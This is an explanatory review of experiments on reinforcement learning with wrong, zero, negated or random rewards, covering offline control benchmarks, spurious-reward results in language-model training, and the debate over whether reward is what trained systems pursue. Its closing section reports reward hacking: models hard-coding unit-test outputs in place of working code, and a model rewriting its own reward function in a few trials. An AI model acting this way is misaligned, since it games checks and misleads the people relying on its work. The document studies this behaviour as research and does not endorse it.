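PSPI kept the robot upright for essentially the whole episode with every kind of reward label, but only the true reward made it hop forward at full speed. Imitation can't explain this, because the cloned policy stayed up for only 345 steps and scored 26.7, far below PSPI's result with true labels. Return maximisation alone can't explain why the robot stayed upright with negated labels. Those labels subtract about a point for every upright step, so an unconstrained robot would maximise its return by falling at once.

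The recorded falls and the tuning do not explain the drop either. With the falls deleted and β set to 1, PSPI scored 99.1 on true labels and 31.0 on negated ones. The two runs differed only in their labels.

The robot may survive because of the constraint and otherwise behave as the negated labels reward. PSPI's results support this inference only weakly, because its robot also stood almost still with zero labels. ATAC's results are better evidence. Its robot stayed up equally long with zero and negated labels, but moved about half as fast with the negated ones. Tuning selected a lower β for the negated run (0.1 instead of 1), but a lower β pulls ATAC towards the recorded actions, and the robot in the data moved at about 1.4, so the extra pessimism should have kept the speed up.

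Neither algorithm learned to hop backwards under negated labels. Perhaps the data contain no sustained backward hopping, or perhaps training failed to find it.

The walker2d-medium-replay dataset shows a milder version of the same pattern. PSPI scored 84.9 with true labels, 69.9 with zeros, 68.1 with random numbers and 56.2 with negated labels, and it kept the robot upright for more than 900 steps in all four cases. Even the lowest score is nearly four times the behaviour policy's 14.8. The reward labels affected how well the robot walked, but the data kept PSPI from learning the worst ways of walking.

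Some of the other drops on hopper-medium-replay are weak evidence about the reward's effect. With negated reward labels, IQL's score dropped from 61.0 to 3.5 and CQL's from 79.7 to 5.8, but with true labels and the falls deleted from the data, they scored only 6.1 and 4.4.

### Two gaits in one dataset

Halfcheetah-medium-expert is a cleaner test. It combines equal amounts of data from a medium policy, which scores 40.7, and an expert, which scores 88.1. Its episodes never end early, so deleted falls and length bias cannot affect the result. A policy can stay inside the data by running with either gait.

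| Algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| PSPI | 86.7 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

With negated labels, all four algorithms ended near the level of the slower policy. Behaviour cloning scored 67.9, so each algorithm had moved well away from the average of the data, towards higher labelled reward. Tuning selected the same setting for true and negated labels in each algorithm, so differences in settings do not confound this comparison. ATAC used β = 0.1 with all four kinds of label.

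Surprisingly, CQL scored higher with zero labels (81.2) than with true ones (75.2). When Li and colleagues ran CQL with a larger network and a different form of policy, the order reversed, with 88.0 for true labels and 75.5 for zeros. The score with negated labels hardly changed, at 42.6. So the apparent advantage of zero labels depends on the network and form of policy, but CQL fell to the slower gait with negated labels in both setups.

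The negated scores are also higher than plain return maximisation would produce. A cheetah rewarded for moving backwards should run backwards, and it would score about −95 if it ran as fast as the expert runs forwards. None of the four scored anywhere near that low.

These scores are also too high for the strictest reading of support-restricted maximisation. Single trajectories in this dataset score from about 0 to nearly 100, so the support includes some very poor running, and a policy that found the worst of it should have scored well below 40. The algorithms seem to have selected between the two common gaits rather than the rare failures, as expected if "support" in practice means behaviour that the data cover densely.

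### Data that serve many tasks

In hopper and halfcheetah, the recorded policies had all learned from the task's own reward to some degree. The Maze2D data instead record a ball rolling between randomly chosen places in a maze, but the policy is scored on reaching one particular place. Nothing about how the recordings begin or end distinguishes that place from the others.

In experiments by Shin and colleagues on the medium-sized maze, AWR scored 134.6 with the true reward, 34.5 with every reward set to zero, and 30.5 with every reward set to the dataset's average. A random policy scored 44.8, so training without reward information was worse than no training. With zero rewards, AWR copies the data, in which the ball wanders between random targets, so the learned policy wanders too.

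A reward function can recover most of the lost performance without being exact. In a user study, six volunteers compared pairs of clips from the maze recordings, and the best version of the learning method scored 122.6 with a reward fitted to their answers.

The most direct demonstration in the same paper uses CartPole, in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to it. Shin and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the pole drops, and recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 random actions each. They then learned three reward functions from preferences and trained a policy on each, using the same recordings every time. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that showed each behaviour.

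| Rewarded behaviour | Steps in the data | Steps after training on that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

If the algorithm only imitated its data, it would learn the same behaviour for all three rewards. A policy that spins the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps has at most 10 left to spin it clockwise, but the policy trained on the clockwise reward spun it clockwise for 128. The reward therefore determined which way the pole turned, even though the data were very poor.

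### How the hypotheses fare

The next table compares these results with the predictions. The imitation column uses the measured score of a cloned policy, which for Maze2D is AWR trained with every reward set to zero.

| Case | Plain return maximisation | Plain imitation | Maximisation within the support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay, PSPI, negated | Falls at once | 26.7, falls after 345 steps | Stays up, moves forward as little as possible | 31.0, stays up |
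| Halfcheetah-medium-expert, negated | Runs backwards, far below 0 | 67.9 | Slower gait or worse | 37.9 to 42.4 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert, true | As fast as possible | 67.9 | Faster gait | 75.2 to 94.8 |
| Maze2D-medium, AWR, true | Reaches the target | 34.5 | Reaches the target | 134.6 |

Only one of the three hypotheses, maximisation within the support of the data, fits every row. The Maze2D result rules out imitation but is consistent with both of the others, because the data cover the route to the target.

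Offline reinforcement learning algorithms stay close to their data when pessimism or weighted cloning constrains them strongly. When that constraint is weak, an algorithm can move closer to plain return maximisation, as some runs with partly and wholly wrong rewards suggest.

### Labels with flipped signs

In *Mind the Gap* (2023), Li, Hu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the survival-instinct experiments, flipped the signs of half or all of the rewards in 12 D4RL datasets. They trained TD3+BC, IQL and CQL on the altered data and scored the policies on the true reward. Behaviour cloning averaged 39.5 on the same datasets.

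| Algorithm | True rewards | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |

Average scores fall steadily as the reward labels get worse, and every algorithm scores below behaviour cloning with either kind of wrong label. These results are very different from the robust ones that made the phenomenon known.

The half-flipped rewards, described as "partially correct", carry less information than that name suggests. If a fraction p of the labels is flipped at random, the expected label for a state and action with true reward r is (1 − p)r − pr, or (1 − 2p)r. With a quarter flipped, that is half the true reward, which still ranks the actions correctly. With half flipped, it is zero, so an algorithm that averages over many similar transitions has only noise to learn from, and the size of that noise grows with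 the true reward. Flipping a quarter of the signs would have been a better test of partly correct rewards.

The fully flipped rewards are the same as negated labels, so the two teams' results can be compared directly.

| Dataset, negated labels | IQL, Li and colleagues | IQL, *Mind the Gap* | CQL, Li and colleagues | CQL, *Mind the Gap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 34.7 | 35.4 | 42.7 | 4.1 |
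| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 18.1 | 1.8 | 32.4 | −1.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 37.9 | 35.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |
| hopper-medium | 63.0 | 35.5 | 89.0 | 11.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 94.5 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 11.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.5 | 3.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 70.7 | 20.9 | 28.0 | 16.6 |

Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the gap. Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker2d data, and *Mind the Gap* describes no such step. Li and colleagues also used the true score to tune each algorithm separately for each kind of label.

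For IQL, the falls look like the larger factor. The two sets of results are close on halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert, where there are no falls, but differ by 27 to 81 points on the hopper and walker2d datasets in the table. They also differ on halfcheetah-medium-replay, so something else contributes too. For CQL, tuning must matter a lot, because its scores differ by more than 30 points on every halfcheetah dataset. The tuned runs on those datasets used α = 100, which makes CQL close to behaviour cloning.

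If the falls did stay in the data, these runs have the combination that the survival-instinct experiments lacked, and the results fit the theory's prediction that the robot should fall quickly. A hopper that stays up without moving backwards scores at least 31, and most of the hopper scores with fully flipped rewards are below that. On hopper-medium-replay, CQL scored 0.0, a true return of about −20. Since hopper gives a point for every upright step, a negative return means the robot lurched backwards, and the low total suggests that it soon fell. Lurching backwards and soon falling is close to ideal under the flipped labels. PSPI, trained on flipped labels from the same source but with the falls removed, stayed upright for 1,000 steps.

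CQL's results on the halfcheetah-random dataset are the clearest sign of an algorithm pursuing a wrong reward beyond its data. CQL scored 20.0 with true rewards and −38.4 with the sign of every reward flipped. The second score corresponds to a return of about −5,050, or −5 per step. The effort penalty can explain at most 0.6 of the 5 points lost per step, so the cheetah must have been running backwards fast. Random actions rarely produce fast running in either direction, so the policy had probably left the states in its data. In the survival-instinct experiments, CQL with α = 100 scored −5.4 on the same dataset with negated rewards.

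The team's own method, reward gap minimisation, lost much less. It averaged 54.1 with true rewards, 52.0 with half flipped and 41.9 with all flipped. It learns to correct the reward labels so that the resulting policy visits roughly the same states and actions as an expert demonstration. Its robustness therefore comes largely from the one expert trajectory it received on these tasks, which gave it information that the other three algorithms did not have.

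### Missing rewards

A more common problem in practice is a large dataset in which only some steps have reward labels. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving the unlabelled steps a reward of zero often helps. Unlike in the zero-reward experiments, the algorithm still has true rewards for part of the data.

Labelling the extra data with zero reward makes sense when zero is the lowest reward the task allows. Suppose γ = 0.9 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A behaviour in the data with known rewards that earns 0.5 per step forever has a discounted return of 5. A behaviour that stays in the zero-labelled data forever has a return of 0, so the algorithm doesn't favour it. But taking three zero-labelled steps to reach the first behaviour gives a return of 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, so the policy can still use the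 extra data to reach known rewards.

The same labels do harm when zero is a high reward. If true rewards lie between −1 and 0, behaviour labelled with its true reward of −0.5 per step has a value of −5, while any behaviour labelled zero has a value of 0, however bad it is. Even when zero is a low reward, the method undervalues good behaviour that appears only in the unlabelled data.

*Mind the Gap* tests zero-labelling on simulated robots with rewards between 0 and 1. Each training set combined labelled data from the target task with data from a related task, such as running data for a robot that should walk. One method calculated the correct target-task rewards for the borrowed data, and a variant set them to zero. Over six combinations, the average return was 495 with correct rewards and 391 with zeros.

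Results varied widely around the average. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, labelling the borrowed data with zero rewards worked almost as well as using the correct rewards when the data came from jumping (522 against 534), but far worse when it came from running (156 against 528). The published results don't include training without the borrowed data, so it is unclear whether the zero-labelled data helped.

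Even correct rewards can fail because they are all too high or too low. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze, and the original reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the goal after T steps is worth γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. If an experimenter subtracts 1 from every reward, it is worth −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Both values increase linearly with γᵀ, so both versions rank all policies in the same order, and a perfect optimiser would not need the subtraction. Yet TD3+BC, IQL and CQL all scored 0 on two medium-sized mazes with the original reward, and *Mind the Gap* notes that the papers introducing IQL and CQL subtracted 1 in their own experiments.

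### What a sound test requires

An algorithm can score well when trained on a wrong reward even if it follows that reward. Suppose a dataset supports three gaits, with true scores of 90, 92 and 94. An algorithm that follows its reward labels perfectly will score 94 with true labels and 90 with negated ones, and a cloned policy might score 92. With ordinary variation between seeds, an experimenter could easily conclude that the labels had no effect. This could explain the hopper-medium result, because a strong length bias leaves few bad policies that stay inside the data.

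An algorithm can score low under wrong labels without having followed them. Training may have been unstable, as with IQL and CQL once the falls were gone. When every label is zero, the algorithm may only have picked one of many equally ranked policies.

Using several rewards helps with both problems, especially if each favours a different behaviour that the data support. An experimenter could train one policy on reward A and another on reward B, then score both policies on both rewards. If the reward labels decide the behaviour, each policy should outscore the other on the reward it was trained on, whereas neither should if training has broken down. The CartPole experiment comes closest to this design, although it used random data and did not include zero or negated labels as controls.

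The dataset should contain several ways to survive, and a researcher should check this before training. The two halves of halfcheetah-medium-expert are a good example because their scores are known separately and W is at least the difference between those scores, about 47 points.

Experiments also need to vary the strength of the pessimism and report results for every setting. On halfcheetah-medium with negated labels, CQL scored 42.7 in one experiment and 4.1 in the other. Taken alone, the first score would suggest that CQL is robust to wrong rewards, and the second that it follows them. Li and colleagues published scores only for their tuned settings, so their results don't show how the score changes with the strength of the pessimism.

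The last requirement is to score each policy on its training reward as well as the true one. None of the wrong-label benchmark results above include the return on the training reward, but for negated labels it is easy to calculate, because it is the true return with its sign changed. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL's policy had a return of about −4,980 under the negated reward and the cloned policy about −8,150, so CQL clearly improved on the data when judged by the reward it trained on.

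On hopper-medium the same calculation gives the opposite result. ATAC's policy had a return of about −2,960 under the negated reward it trained on, while the cloned policy, which fell sooner, had about −1,710. If the constraint rules out falling, this comparison is unfair to ATAC, and its return should instead be compared with the best return that any policy that stays up could reach under the same reward. That figure is missing, so it is unclear how much of ATAC's poor return came from staying within the data and how much from a failure to optimise.

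## Wrong rewards in training that collects its own data

Every experiment so far used a fixed dataset. In online training the policy generates its own data, so a wrong reward affects both what the policy learns and what data it collects next.

### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and the main algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning build on it. It runs the policy for one episode and then adjusts the policy's weights θ:

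θ ← θ + η × R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

R is the return, η is a small step size, and the sum of gradients is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The update makes those actions more likely if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every reward is zero, the update is zero and the policy never changes.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Averaged over many attempts, the update to its preference for the right answer is proportional to:

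p(1 − p) × (average reward for right answers − average reward for wrong answers)

With p = 0.5, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones gives 0.25. Negating the reward gives −0.25, so the model learns to avoid the right answer. A coin-flip reward gives zero because right and wrong answers both earn 0.5 on average, although individual updates still change the model at random.

A faulty checker shrinks this difference but doesn't necessarily reverse it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy rewards, measures a checker's quality by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and the average update still points in the right direction but is 60% as large as it would be with a perfect checker.

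The explanation for the offline results therefore doesn't by itself apply to training that collects its own data. With every reward set to zero, ATAC learned to hop from recorded data, but REINFORCE would not change an untrained robot's policy. With negated rewards, a hopper trained online should learn to fall, because it has neither a fixed dataset nor pessimism to keep it upright.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tests faulty rewards in online control tasks where the true reward is rare and a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) supplies rewards. False positives (rewards for states that don't meet the goal) lowered the final training score more than false negatives (missed rewards) did. A likely reason is that an online learner returns to wherever it was rewarded and so collects more false rewards there, while a missed reward mostly slows it down.

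An experimenter who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and co-authors, who used the error rates to construct a reward that is right on average. For rewards of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is (observed reward − false positive rate) / J. The formula works even for fully reversed rewards, where J is −1, but it can't correct random rewards, where J is 0, because they carry no information about the true reward.

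### Mathematics from random rewards

One result seemed to contradict this. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics questions with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer, and some of the models improved greatly.

They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters. They changed only the reward function. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The table gives its gains after 300 training steps.

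| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer matching a majority-vote label that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The "incorrect" reward is given only for one particular wrong answer, so it differs from a negated reward, which would reward every wrong answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these incorrect labels are close to the right value, so matching one takes mostly correct reasoning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the concern that model-generated labels assumed to be wrong can include right ones, so it rechecks its own labels.

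Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models and found that the gains largely disappeared in other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards and stayed roughly flat with spurious ones. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards.

The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

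### How a random reward could have an effect

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm derived from REINFORCE. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens (words or parts of words) in responses with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with negative advantage.

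If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the chance of a reward to zero. With random rewards, a response's advantage is positive or negative by chance and averages zero. Even when most of the rewarded responses are correct, random rewards don't favour correct responses, because most of the penalised ones are correct too.

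The proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how far the policy moves when GRPO makes several updates from one batch of responses. With a limit of 20%, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 never does, since a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits the chance gains of rare tokens but not those of common ones, so the random updates no longer cancel out and the model shifts towards what it already tends to write.

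A lower limit also stops the probability of tokens with negative advantage from falling too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. The net change in entropy depends on which limit has more influence.

Drifting towards existing habits improves the score only if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have accounted for roughly half of the reported gain, raising the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%.

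Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Starting each of the model's answers with a statement that it would use Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded only correctly formatted answers that contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still improved its MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so the use of code can't fully explain the gains.

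Three sets of runs tested the effect of clipping by removing it in different ways. None gave a reliable improvement during 650 steps of training, though runs with some random seeds improved by chance.

### Weak baselines and memorised problems

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than official or standardised evaluations did. Some trained models scored lower than the original models did when tested properly. Training may therefore have taught the models little more than how to handle the test's format, and a better prompt could have the same effect.

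Other measurements support this objection. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.7% on MATH-500. The 70.8% reached with random rewards is about 7 points higher, although the two teams' test settings may have differed. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training.

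Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

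Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only this first part. The pattern matches the AIME results in *Spurious Rewards*, where random rewards helped much more on the 2024 questions than the wrong rewards did on the 2025 questions.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With true rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, quickly made the model worse. These results match what the average REINFORCE update predicts for J values of 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

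Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the original gains. The experiment shows that random rewards don't generally teach mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about contamination. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in ways other than being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule assumes part of the conclusion, since a model could also improve on a question it had never seen.

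### Doubts about clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and got different results. Scores often improved in runs without clipping and could get worse in runs with it. Clipping lowered entropy as expected, but scores rose in some runs where entropy increased, so the gains can't always come from a narrower range of responses.

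They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That ratio alone can't rule out an effect from clipping over several hundred updates, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, while a bias can build up. Over n independent updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n and a steady push of size 1 adds up to n, so the two are equal after 289 updates. Clipping may not push steadily in one direction, however, and the unclipped runs are better evidence than the ratio against an effect from clipping.

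Chen and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, then collapsed around step 150. They take this gain, and the fact that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, as evidence against contamination. But they also report that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so contamination remains a possible cause.

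Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They define damage as the push towards correct answers that is lost when random rewards replace true ones. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. For groups of 16, that is 4 with 8 correct responses and 1.75 with 14. Since random rewards give no average push towards correct answers, the formula measures the push that true rewards would have given. Losing less of this push can help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

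Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The papers by Shao, Wu and Chen contradict one another on the role of clipping or contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, lists them as published at three major conferences. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and co-authors (2025), who found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse.

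Researchers agree more on how to interpret the gains. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still favour clipping as the explanation, but say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that do not reflect real improvements in capability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a control in future experiments, as Li and colleagues had recommended using wrong labels as a control for offline benchmarks.

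Partly wrong rewards are a separate case because J can stay well above zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write code, using rewards with varying amounts of error. Average results stayed within 1 percentage point of error-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. If the errors are symmetric flips, J is 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.4 at 30%.

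### Comparing the two phenomena

Both findings involve good scores after training on bad rewards, but they arise in different ways.

| | Offline control | Language models trained online |
|---|---|---|
| What plays the part of the dataset | Recorded transitions, fixed throughout | The model's own responses, which reflect its earlier training and change as it learns |
| What keeps the policy close to it | Pessimism or a cloning term | Small updates with no consistent direction, possibly helped by clipping |
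| What supplies the useful behaviour | Positive data bias, or a competent behaviour policy | Existing habits and memorised answers |
| Effect of zero rewards | Can produce a good policy | No change |
| Effect of fully negated rewards | Can produce a good policy if the data bias is strong | Loss of ability on new problems |

Another difference is that an offline control policy usually starts with random weights and has to learn the task from the dataset, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve many of the problems. Its score with a good prompt before this training is therefore the closest equivalent of the behaviour-cloning baseline.

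The constraint is also weaker in the online case. Pessimism steers a policy back towards its data, whereas random updates have no consistent direction. Chen and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty would pull a changed model back to the original if all rewards were zero, as in the closed-form policy given earlier.

### Language models trained on fixed responses

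Language models can also train offline, on stored responses or on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. These methods do not automatically have the pessimism that protected the control policies. In the simplest method that Oh and colleagues test, each stored response y to a question x has a reward R of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and training maximises the average of:

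R × π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

The exponent adjusts for the response's length |y|. Setting R to zero removes the update, as in REINFORCE. Flipping the sign of R makes the wrong responses more likely and the right ones less likely. The data are fixed, but this objective has no term that rewards staying close to them.

Even correct labels can cause damage here, because right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem share many steps, so making a wrong solution less likely can also make the right one less likely. Oh and colleagues observed this during training, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the method eventually caused a sudden drop in accuracy. They address this by forecasting how unlikely a wrong response is about to become and reducing its penalty early.

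Choosing among responses without training the model that writes them is a closer parallel to pessimism. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 512 responses to each question. They compared picking a response by the highest score from a reward model (a network that estimates quality), by how typical the response was, and by a combination of the two. To measure typicality, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and treated a small prediction error as a sign that a response was typical.

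| Benchmark | Reward model | Typicality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Picking a typical response and ignoring the reward model's score worked better on all three benchmarks than picking the response with the highest score. Adding the score back helped slightly on GSM8K and hurt results on the other two. The MATH-500 row deserves little weight, because Oh and colleagues measured the same language model at 43.2% on that benchmark with no selection, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the marking. On GSM8K they measured it at 77.5% with no selection, so most of the 80.3% came from the model's ordinary responses. Picking typical responses mainly avoided the odd ones that the reward model overrated.

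## The argument over whether reward is what a trained system pursues

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about whether training a system on a reward makes it pursue reward. If it does, a capable system might take control of whatever issues the reward instead of doing its task. People on one side have cited the survival-instinct experiments as evidence.

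### Turner's two claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. He argues that reward changes the network by making some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation. In his view, a reward function is usually not a utility function, which states how good outcomes are relative to one another.

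He defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task were to get pizza, it would take the reward and skip the pizza. The agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to obtain it.

The argument for the prediction rests on credit assignment, the process by which training identifies and strengthens the computations that led to a reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are probably about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will never have acted for the sake of button presses. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would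 train the robot to care about something else.

Training selects for policies that get high reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in its environment. Training then favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it.

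He allows that reward could become the goal in some conditions. An agent that already acts for the sake of reward would have that motive strengthened each time it succeeded. Some algorithms that store a value for every state provably find the policy with the highest return, even if the return comes from tampering with the reward. But the proofs assume that the agent explores more thoroughly than he thinks any sensible real agent would. AIXI, a theoretical agent, maximises reward by definition. Very broad training might also favour reward-seeking, because reward may be the only thing that tasks such as solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He also expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, as a secondary value.

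In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor. These methods normally collect their own data, so the survival-instinct experiments, which used fixed data, come from a different setting.

The second claim also fits REINFORCE better than Q-learning. Q-learning adds the recorded rewards into its value estimates and ranks actions by those estimates, which is close to treating reward as a measure of relative goodness. But the finished policy may still not optimise reward. In the earlier two-state example, the trained robot's value estimates were 1 for stepping and 0 for stopping. If the reward then changed to 10 for stopping and 0 for stepping, the robot would keep stepping, because nothing updates its estimates after training.

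Philosophers face a similar split when they ask what reward corresponds to in people and animals. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx sets out two demands: reward should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner holds that a signal can drive learning without being what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Replies to Turner

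A May 2023 reply accepts a narrow version of the prediction, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. It adds that researchers still target reward when they design algorithms, since they keep methods that achieve high reward, though they also care about efficiency and generality. The reply therefore predicts that policies will look more like maximisers when they come from algorithms built to be strong maximisers, such as Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment.

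In the wrong-reward experiments, for example, Li and colleagues chose ATAC's pessimism setting by its score on the true reward, even when every training label was zero. The experimenters were therefore targeting the true reward in a run where the algorithm had no access to it.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "agent" for both the training algorithm and the policy it produces. Turner recounts challenging a talk in which, as he understood it, Yoshua Bengio claimed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that the two were discussing different things, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the trained policy pursues. Turner disagreed because he understood Bengio to mean that trained policies would maximise reward even in situations unlike their training, though he says Bengio later seemed to retreat from this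 claim.

Other critics consider the essay irrelevant. One argues that it covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that language models do optimise reward, which is why they exploit flawed tests. A common example is a model that hard-codes the outputs expected by unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) instead of writing the function it was asked for. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, also counts such behaviour by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as real reward-seeking. He considers this compatible with the essay's basic point that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

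Turner answered in December 2025 that hard-coding takes advantage of a badly specified task and does not amount to optimising the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

This answer relies on a narrower test than the 2022 definition, which did not require tampering. If unit tests are faulty, so that a correct program fails and a hard-coded one passes, a model that reliably hard-codes its answers is choosing reward over doing the task. Most reports of test hacking can't show that a model made this choice, because a correct program would usually have passed too, and the model may have failed to write one. Even the faulty-test case wouldn't show whether the model was trying to get reward or trying to pass tests, because the two always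 went together in its training.

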